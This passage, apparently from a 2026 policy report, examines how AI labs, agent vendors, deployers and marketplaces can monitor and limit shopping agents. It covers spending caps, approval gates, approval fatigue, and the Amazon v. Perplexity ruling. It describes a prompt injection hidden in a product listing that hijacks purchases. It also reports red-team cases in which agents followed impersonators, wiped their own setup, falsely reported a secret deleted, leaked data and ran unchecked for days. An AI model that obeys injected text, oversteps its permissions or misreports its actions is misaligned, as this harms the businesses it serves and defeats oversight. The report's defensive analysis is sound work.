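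These internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually full view of the scam, but it still could not verify the group's claim that it was taking thousands of dollars a day. In another case in the same report, OpenAI needed evidence from X as well as its own logs to match comments generated by one ChatGPT account to posts from six X accounts.

OpenAI reported further bans during 2026:

- In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China.
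- In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered a scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI banned its accounts and blocked new registrations.
- In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, the Iranian one had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

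These cases show that a laboratory can connect accounts and act on what it finds, but not how often it succeeds, because the reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught. Most of the cases involve people using a chatbot to write text, rather than agents that buy and sell. In the hijacked purchase, the fraudster needs no account with the laboratory, so the laboratory would have to notice the same hidden text arriving in requests from many vendors. It is better placed to do this than anyone except the marketplace.

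### Throttling, suspension and withdrawal

A developer can throttle a vendor's account, limiting how many requests it can make in a given time. This slows a runaway agent but, unlike suspending the account, lets the vendor's other customers keep working. Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it, so it makes sense mainly when the fault lies in the model itself.

False alarms make automatic suspension a poor response to most warnings. Suppose a laboratory runs a classifier for hijacked purchases on a million exchanges, ten of which involve a hijack. If the classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, the laboratory gets nine correct warnings and about 500 false ones. Suspending a vendor over each warning would do far more harm than the fraud. Holding the order and checking with the seller would cause little disruption, but the vendor has to do this because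 the laboratory can only withhold the model's reply.

### What laboratories can measure about agents in use

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also shows how much a laboratory can learn about agents that other firms build. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API and used Claude to classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

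These averages are weak evidence about online commerce, because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while e-commerce and each of the other smaller fields made up no more than a few percent. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were carried out. It also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later, so the true share with human involvement may be higher than 73%.

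Anthropic also has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong to the same run. In the marketplace example, the laboratory may receive the order for 4,000 cases without being able to link it reliably to the faulty stock figure behind it, unless the vendor's software sends both in one request. Anthropic can follow a whole task in Claude Code, which it builds itself. This allowed it to measure how the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The underlying models are the same in both cases, but Anthropic can see more in Claude Code because it also develops the agent.

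### Controls in the agent developer's software

The vendor can put limits in ordinary code that the model cannot change. The model may fail to follow an instruction to spend no more than $500, or hidden text in a listing may override it. A harness that rejects every order above $500 enforces the limit regardless of what the model writes.

Restricting the agent's tools works similarly. An ordering tool that accepts only approved suppliers removes most of the danger of the hijacked purchase, while a general browser tool lets the agent buy from anyone. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, can limit the damage from faulty code or a malicious download. ChatGPT Agent's virtual computer, for example, has limited network access. But a sandbox is less useful against a bad purchase, because the agent has to act outside the sandbox to buy anything.

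The vendor also sets the default for when an agent must ask for approval. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent requires approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet works on its own once a user gives it a task. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those triggered by an event can run without it. These defaults matter because many customers will never change them. However, too many prompts can lead people to approve without reading.

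Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reduces how often the agent prompts users with several layers of control. Sandboxing and lists of permitted commands cover many actions, so a classifier reviews only the small share that needs judgement and blocks about 4% of those. The system then sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Similarly, if a purchasing agent's order from an unknown supplier were blocked, the agent could try an approved supplier before interrupting the seller.

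Many businesses limit how long an agent runs on its own. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before they needed human intervention. The most prominent browser agents are much less constrained. Staufer and colleagues found, for example, that users of Comet cannot easily intervene until it finishes.

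When these limits fail, the vendor needs logs and a way to stop the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call and tool call would cost too much, and point to cybersecurity, where firms may record only one in a thousand network packets. Sampling at this rate would miss almost every bad order. A vendor could instead record every order and payment, along with what the model had just read, and sample only routine page views.

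A stop function should cut off the agent's access to its tools directly, so that it works even if the model ignores an instruction to stop. It should also be able to stop one agent without stopping the others. Staufer and colleagues found that some business products can only stop all of a customer's agents at once, so a seller might have to shut down its customer service agent to stop a pricing agent's error.

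### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index records what developers had made public by 31 December 2025, so its figures show how thoroughly a seller or marketplace could check these controls before trusting an agent.

| Documented safeguard or disclosure | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for reporting security weaknesses | 18 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
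| A sandbox or isolated virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

A *system card* is a developer's report on a system's risks and testing. Four of the 30 agents had their own cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the tools, memory and permissions a vendor adds can create risks that tests of the model alone would miss. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

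Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the index. Business agents, the group closest to the vendor's product, had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

An agent may have safeguards that the researchers did not find, because they relied on public sources, did not test the agents, and received substantive comments from only four companies. But a seller choosing between two pricing agents also lacks this information, and cannot reward the more careful vendor if neither publishes its tests.

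### Privacy, retention and other companies' clouds

A developer that reads more of its customers' text will catch more problems, but it will also see their prices, suppliers and personal data. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool for its study and says privacy constraints kept it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. Automating the checks and having people review only the most serious warnings would expose less data, but reviewers would have less context for judging whether an order was genuine.

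Retention terms, which set how long a laboratory may keep customers' text, limit investigations. Suppose a laboratory deletes its logs after 30 days. A buyer will usually notice an ordering error within that time, when the goods arrive. A parallel price rise may take months to notice, and by then the laboratory will have deleted the reasoning behind the early increases. Longer retention would help investigators but would also leave more commercial data exposed to theft or misuse. One compromise is to keep most text briefly and preserve only the records connected to a reported incident.

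A vendor may also buy access to a laboratory's model through another company's cloud service. The contracts between the companies then determine who keeps the logs, who runs the classifiers and who can suspend the vendor. If the contracts are unclear, each company may assume that another is doing the monitoring. Nine of the agents in the index also let users choose between models from different suppliers. A customer could split its work between two laboratories, leaving each with only part of the evidence, or move to another laboratory after a suspension.

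Open weights remove most of the laboratory's control. Once a vendor has downloaded a model, the laboratory cannot suspend the vendor, withdraw the model or force the vendor to run a classifier, and further training can stop the model from refusing requests. The vendor can still enforce spending limits and supplier lists, because these are part of the harness. If the harness is also open source, as it is for seven products in the index, a technically skilled user can remove those checks too, so the developers' safeguards depend on the user's cooperation.

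### The three marketplace failures

The vendor can do much more than the laboratory about the ordering error. It holds the seller's past sales, so its software could block any order above, say, three times the usual monthly amount until the seller confirms it. This check would catch an oversized order caused by a hallucinated stock figure, even if the model's reasoning looked sensible. It would also delay some genuine orders before a holiday, so the seller needs to be able to adjust the limit.

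Both developers can help prevent the hijacked purchase. The laboratory can train the model to treat text in a listing as information rather than instructions, and look for the same attack across its customers. The vendor can restrict payments to approved suppliers. This restriction does not depend on recognising the malicious text, so it may still work when the laboratory's training and classifiers both fail.

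The parallel price rise is much harder for either developer to detect. A laboratory whose model sets prices for several rival sellers may have the model's reasoning for all of those prices, but to spot the pattern it would have to compare its customers' pricing strategies, which they may well refuse to allow. It also doesn't learn which prices went live. The vendor could cap how quickly its agent raises prices and run several copies against each other in a simulated market before release. But its customers are the sellers, who profit when prices rise, so it has little commercial reason to do either.

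## What can deployers see and stop?

The deployer knows what the agent is for. The seller of phone accessories gave the agent its task and its access to money, and will find out whether the goods sell. The seller may also know things that aren't in any database, for example that a phone model is about to go out of fashion or that a school has promised to buy 300 cases.

However, deployers often apply this knowledge too late to stop an order. They therefore contribute most before the agent starts, by deciding what it may do without asking.

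### Controls on the ordering error

Suppose the agent normally orders 400 cases at $2 each. At 2 a.m. one night, the model hallucinates a low stock figure, and the agent orders 4,000 cases for $8,000.

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. This agent needs to read the stock count, search wholesale listings and place orders, but it doesn't need to change the seller's bank details or read customers' messages. Least privilege would not prevent the error, because the agent must be able to place orders, but it would stop a confused or hijacked agent from doing other kinds of damage. It causes no delays once the seller has set it up.

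A cap of 1,000 cases per order would block the order before it reached the supplier. But the agent might then place ten orders of 400, each under the cap. A second cap of 1,000 cases a week would stop the third, leaving the seller with 800 cases. The vendor can build both settings, but only the seller knows the right numbers. IMDA advises deployers to prefer fixed limits like these to instructions in a prompt, and to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

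An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. IMDA recommends gates for high-stakes or irreversible steps. If the seller wakes at eight, the gate would delay the night's order by six hours. That rarely matters for phone cases, but the seller could miss a short-lived discount. The request also has to include enough information for the seller to judge it. "Order 4,000 cases?" is easy to approve without checking, but if the request also showed a stock count of 12, the count would look wrong to anyone who had been in the storeroom that day.

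An action log would show afterwards that the agent had used a false stock count, so the seller could fix the cause. The log should come from the software that carries out the actions, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. An alert, such as a text message about any order more than twice the usual size, lets the order go ahead but gives the seller a chance to cancel before the supplier ships.

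A stop function prevents further bad orders but does not reverse those already placed. The seller can stop the agent by revoking its access to the marketplace account, which works whatever the agent's software is doing. Reversing an order depends on other firms, such as the supplier, which may accept a cancellation within the hour, charge a fee for returns after delivery, or refuse both.

| Control | Effect on the order for 4,000 cases | Delay |
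|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | None, but limits other damage | None |
| Quantity and spending caps | Block it, or most of it if the agent splits the order | Only for genuine orders above the cap |
| Approval gate | Blocks it if the seller reads the request properly | Minutes to a night for each order |
| Action log | Explains it afterwards | None |
| Alert | Allows cancellation if the seller reads it in time | None |
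| Stop function | Prevents a repeat | Halts the agent's other work |
| Reversal | Recovers some of the money | Days or weeks for a refund |

The easiest good arrangement is to let the agent place orders up to a cap and require the seller's approval for anything larger. The seller then reviews only the few large orders. This would miss repeated small mistakes, such as ordering 100 unwanted cases every week, so the seller should still compare the log with the storeroom from time to time.

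### What agents did with few limits

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when a deployer sets almost none of these controls. The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, who corresponds to the deployer, and its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access. The agents communicated mostly through email and the chat service Discord, and they could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

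In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked an agent to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation twice, and then wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The agent had sought approval for a drastic step from the researcher instead of its owner. An approval gate therefore has to check who is approving, which an agent can't do reliably by reading a chat.

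If a chat message can stop an agent, an impostor may be able to stop it too, or take it over. In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match an owner's. In the original channel, the agent detected that the user ID did not match and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

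Other agents disclosed information to people with no right to it. One gave a stranger the details of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, but then forwarded an entire email that included it. Businesses would be safer keeping such data out of the agent's mailbox.

Some agents also kept working long after anyone needed them to. Two agents, each told to reply to the other's messages, continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens cost little, so a spending alert might never have gone off, but a limit on running time would have ended the exchange on the first day. In a separate test, about ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed an email server, and the agent did not warn its owner.

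The researchers aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often they do. The agents resisted many attacks, including more than 14 attempts to claim false authority through fake system commands and role play. The software was immature, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. A seller whose agent can only call a capped ordering tool faces a much smaller risk. But the destructive cases needed no technical skill, only access to a chat or an inbox, and many businesses want their agents to answer messages from strangers.

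### How carefully people approve

Approval gates depend on people reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

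Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions went on.

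This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after many routine requests. The exact figures may not apply to a shop, because a seller is spending their own money, while the testers were not working on their own projects and would not have been harmed by a mistake. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check that performed so well. That check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so without data on the shop's stock it may not flag an order for 4,000 phone cases. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

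Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which of the two to use, so the groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, says these users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

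Both descriptions fit the numbers, but neither shows whether the supervision works. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were mostly steering the work, which is different from catching a dangerous action. A person also has to be present to interrupt, so a seller who leaves an agent running overnight can't stop it while asleep.

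*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. IMDA suggests watching for it by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, an executive at the software company Make offers the rule of thumb that a reviewer who approves 99% of proposals is probably not checking them. That rule is too simple, because a careful reviewer will also approve 99% if the agent is right 99% of the time. A business could learn more by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally adding an obviously bad order to the queue, disabled so that it can't go through if someone approves it.

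How an agent asks for approval also matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety. Still, a seller may do better to review a weekly buying plan than to approve each order.

### Alerts, logs and the cost of review

Alerts have a similar weakness. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. They add that people reviewing an agent's work need to understand the business as well as be able to sort alerts.

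Suppose a seller's agent places 100 orders a week and once a year makes a mistake that costs $3,000 after returns. Checking every order for one minute takes about 87 hours a year. If the seller catches mistakes at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, this saves $408 a year on average, or less than $5 per hour of checking. If a cap instead sends the seller only the two most unusual orders each week, and the seller spends five minutes on each and catches 80% of mistakes, checking takes about nine hours a year and saves $2,400, or roughly $280 an hour. This result depends on the cap picking out the right orders, but even if the seller caught only 20% of mistakes this way, each hour would save far more than it would when checking every order.

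The same reasoning supports monitoring in proportion to risk. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* comes from a non-profit group that works with AI companies, academics and civil society. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. It names three factors that should decide how much of this an agent needs:

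- the stakes, meaning how serious a failure would be
- reversibility, meaning how easily someone could correct it
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions

An agent that summarises meetings needs little monitoring by this standard, while one that moves money needs a lot. The framework classes starting a financial transaction as irreversible, which would put an order for ten phone cases in the same category as one for 4,000. A seller who applied this literally would monitor every purchase closely and soon grow tired of doing so, so the tiers for a buying agent should also depend on the amount. Partnership on AI itself warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned system may overwhelm its operators.

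A case study published by IMDA describes an agent that handles internal IT requests at Dayos, a business software company. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so the case shows that tiered oversight is practical but not how many mistakes it prevents.

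Srikumar and Nguyen recommend similar tiers and answer the objection that businesses should restrict their agents rather than monitor them. They argue that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. Anyone could predict the ordering error, so a cap is cheaper and more reliable there than a monitor. The nine-day conversation supports their argument better, since few owners would have thought to forbid it.

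Monitoring also needs usable records. Another report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the records that businesses need. Where good logs exist, software can help to read them. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a tool for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, and reports that it was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than prompting a language model to find that step. A seller could use such a tool to trace the 4,000 cases back to the false stock count, but only if the vendor handed over the log.

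### Small sellers and consumers

Large firms have the resources to do most of this. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of independence and sends those at the higher levels to specialist reviewers. A large buyer can also demand logs and test results before it signs a contract. But large firms can still be slow to catch problems. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

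A small seller may have no one to watch the agent and be unable to negotiate the contract. It gets whatever caps, alerts and logs the subscription includes. Its best protection may be a spending limit set outside the product. If the agent pays with a separate card with a $2,000 monthly limit, the bank will refuse the $8,000 order even if the vendor's software lets it through. The limit would not help a seller who buys on credit and pays by invoice, and it does not stop the agent from setting prices too low.

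Small deployers also tend to keep the vendor's defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans to the automated check, unless the customer had chosen otherwise. The larger enterprise customers kept manual approval at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. If Anthropic's tests are right, the small customers got the safer setting sooner, but they relied on Anthropic's judgement and evidence.

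Consumers make few purchases through an assistant, so approving each one is little trouble and unlikely to cause fatigue. But a household has no regular order size to base a cap on, and few people would know how to read a log. A clear confirmation at checkout and a right to cancel are probably worth more to consumers than any monitoring tool.

### Responsibility for what a deployer cannot inspect

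Many businesspeople think the deployer should be responsible for the agent anyway. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of Archive360, tells ITPro that a company can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor when something goes wrong, though he accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect. Several executives in the article work for companies that sell software to businesses, and those companies benefit if their customers are held responsible.

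*Agents of Chaos* leaves open who is responsible for an agent's actions. For the wiped email account, it lists as candidates the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who allowed unrestricted access, and the model's developer. More generally, it asks whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. In a small organisation, one person may fill all three roles.

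A seller can't inspect the model, and few vendors publish their safety tests. The argument against holding the deployer responsible is that nobody can fairly answer for a system they can't examine. The reply is that the seller chose what the agent does and what it can access, and could have limited either. This is convincing for the ordering error, because the seller can cap orders at 1,000 cases without knowing why a model might hallucinate a stock figure, just as an employer can limit a company credit card without understanding the employee who carries it.

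The reply depends on the product having a working cap. If the vendor offers no cap, or the agent can get round it, the seller can only choose whether to use the product. ITPro suggests that businesses should limit an agent's independent authority when they can't establish what influenced an important outcome. That is sensible, but the vendor would have little reason to make its agent easier to inspect if the deployer carried all the responsibility.

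The seller is even less to blame for the hijacked purchase. Turning off a restriction to approved suppliers to find cheaper stock is a knowing risk, but a seller who allowed new suppliers because the vendor advertised protection against hidden instructions had no way to check that claim. The vendor is mainly responsible for that loss, whoever the law requires to pay first.

In the parallel price rise, the seller could cap its prices as easily as it caps orders, but it profits from the increase and may honestly believe that the market has moved.

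## What can platforms and cloud hosts see and stop?

In the hijacked purchase, the fraudster opens a supplier account on the marketplace, writes the listing and collects the money through the marketplace's payment system. The marketplace can therefore see things about the attacker that the vendor and the seller can't, such as when the account opened, whether it shares bank details with a banned account, and how many other buyers have complained. It knows much less about the agent that placed the order.

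### What a platform sees

A marketplace records logins, page requests, listings, orders, payments and disputes for everyone who trades on it. If ten businesses lose money to the same listing, each may think it made a mistake, but the marketplace has all ten complaints.

A marketplace does not see the buyer's instruction or the agent's reasoning. An order from an unknown supplier at twice the usual price might come from a hijacked agent or from a seller who needs the goods urgently. An agent's ordinary mistakes are just as hard to recognise. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* describes a Visa test of 22 AI models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, or more than a fifth of all runs, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's requirements. Each of these purchases would look like a valid order to the marketplace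 until the buyer returned the goods.

The marketplace may not know that an agent is buying. Software that requests a web page normally sends a label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has no published label and operates through an ordinary browser. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity. Amazon still identified and blocked Muse's sessions within two weeks, but it has not explained how it recognized them. Smaller marketplaces may not be able to do the same, and a developer can change its software to avoid detection.

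### Controls on agents

A marketplace can give agents a separate entry point, such as an application programming interface (API), which lets software send structured requests instead of clicking through pages. The marketplace could then supply prices, quantities and supplier records in fixed fields, leaving fraudsters less room to hide instructions. It could also require agents to identify themselves, for example with signed requests. However, agents may still use the ordinary website. Meta's Muse agent uses an API where a service has one and a browser where it doesn't, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*.

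Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which specifies the pages that named programs may fetch. In September 2026, Amazon's file disallowed the whole site for 99 named agents. The file cannot enforce these rules, and Amazon could not use it to exclude Muse because Muse had no name to list.

Rate limits on requests or orders can slow an agent that splits a large order into many small ones. They do little against a hijacked purchase, because the fraudster needs only one order. Software can also get around rate limits. In comments on McCarthy's blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 lawsuit over software for ticket brokers. As he interprets the facts, the software company relayed purchase requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

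Fraud checks compare an order with the account's history. A first order from a new supplier at an unusual price deserves a closer look, whether a person or an agent placed it. But many checks rely on signals that human shoppers give and agents may not. NDTV Profit reports that CAPTCHA tests interrupt agents at checkout, and that Target has unintentionally blocked automated shopping tools.

### Controls on the malicious listing

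The marketplace can do more about the hijacked purchase by checking the listing and the supplier. It could scan each listing when the supplier uploads or edits it, comparing the text in the page's code with the text a shopper would see. This would reveal white text on a white background. The scan would miss a visible instruction, such as one worded as a delivery note, so the marketplace could also send test agents to new listings and check whether the agents do anything strange.

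Removing the listing protects every later visitor, including sellers whose agents have no defences. The marketplace can then look for copies and suspend connected accounts. The fraudster may come back under another name, so the marketplace has reason to treat new suppliers more cautiously for a while.

A marketplace can limit fraud by new suppliers by delaying their payments. Suppose a new supplier sells $10,000 of goods in its first month, and the marketplace holds each payment for 14 days. At a borrowing cost of 12% a year, the delay costs an honest supplier about $46. If one new supplier in 100 is a fraudster who would take the whole $10,000, and buyers complain in time to recover 80% of it, the delay saves an average of $80 per new supplier. With these assumed figures, the savings exceed the cost as long as at least one new supplier in about 170 is a fraudster.

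A payment hold works even if nobody recognises the hidden text, because the buyer only has to notice that the goods are wrong or missing. The marketplace can then refund the buyer from the money it has held. Once it has paid the supplier, a refund comes from its own money or depends on a card company.

None of these measures depends on knowing whether the buyer is an agent, so a law could require them without giving marketplaces a reason to keep agents out.

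The ordering error is harder for the marketplace to stop because there is no bad listing to remove. The marketplace could ask the seller to confirm an order ten times the usual size, but the vendor can make the same check with better information.

### What the cloud host adds

A cloud host can isolate an agent, restrict its network connections and shut it down. For example, Meta says each Muse user's agent has its own virtual machine, a computer that runs as software on shared hardware. A malicious download should then affect only one user, and an operator can stop one agent without stopping the rest. Meta has not named the company whose hardware runs Muse.

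A separate monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse works with stand-ins for the user's passwords, and Sentinel swaps in the real ones as the request leaves the machine. If hidden text caused Muse to send a password to a stranger, the stranger should receive only a useless stand-in. This is Meta's account, and Search Engine Journal found no independent check of it.

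Network limits, like a sandbox, do little to prevent a bad purchase, because the agent needs access to the marketplace. Sentinel could stop a bad order only by judging the order's contents. Meta can build such a monitor because it develops the agent. A company that only rents out machines would normally see encrypted traffic, so its main contribution is to act quickly when someone else reports a problem.

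Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer, so no cloud host can isolate it. Perplexity's servers send the browser instructions, and the host of those servers could cut the instructions off, but that would disable the assistant for everyone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Where the agent runs also mattered in the leading lawsuit over platforms' power to exclude agents. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional feature, the Assistant, that can use a shopper's Amazon account to find and buy products. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not interact with the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

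Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that this concealment interfered with its efforts to manage security risks. It added that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add items to an existing delivery. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity maintained that login details stayed on users' computers and accused Amazon of caring more about showing people adverts.

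Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA, the main US federal anti-hacking law, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order by 17 March.

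On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, and *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the opinion's description. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The user's browser then makes the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly.

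The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person, and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". They therefore reasoned that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. They distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, on which Judge Chesney had relied, because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

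The judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they found the claim that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

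The court decided only what "access" means under the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that gave the company itself entry to Amazon's servers. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. The court refused on 10 September, and no judge asked for a vote.

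The lawsuit continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity employees' own conduct might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. An employee who logs in to Amazon is clearly a person under the Ninth Circuit's reading. The iPhone and iPad claims would also fit that reading if the assistant on those devices reaches Amazon through Perplexity's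 servers.

### What platforms can still do

Platforms may still use technical barriers. Ropes & Gray recommends bot detection, rate limits, login barriers and terms of service that explicitly cover AI agents. It also lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) as possible claims. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won a ruling under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over its collection of public LinkedIn profiles, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

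Amazon used its terms against Muse on 20 September. Shoppers who sent the agent to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use. The shoppers had accepted those conditions as customers, but Meta had not. Although Amazon's complaints were about Meta's conduct, its last resort under its contract with the shopper is to close a paying customer's account. Goldman adds that if many sites write such terms, people could face legal trouble for not checking whether each site permits their agent.

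Anti-hacking law may still apply to other designs. Cooley warns that agents carry a greater legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. Muse runs on a cloud machine, so the August decision doesn't settle its legal position. The ruling may therefore encourage developers to run agents on users' computers, where no cloud host can isolate them or shut them down. A developer could add a sandbox to the user's computer, but the user would have to keep it switched on.

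### How retailers' rules differ

Retailers disagree about what outside agents may do. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) describes Walmart's approach, which includes purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. In the same period that Amazon was blocking Muse, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its system. The table combines these accounts with NDTV Profit's comparison of retailers.

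| Platform | Rule for outside agents | Effect on a hijacked purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agents need its agreement; it blocks Muse and closes its site to many others | Prevents it where the block works |
| eBay | Restricts or blocks certain agent activities | Prevents it if the restriction covers the purchase |
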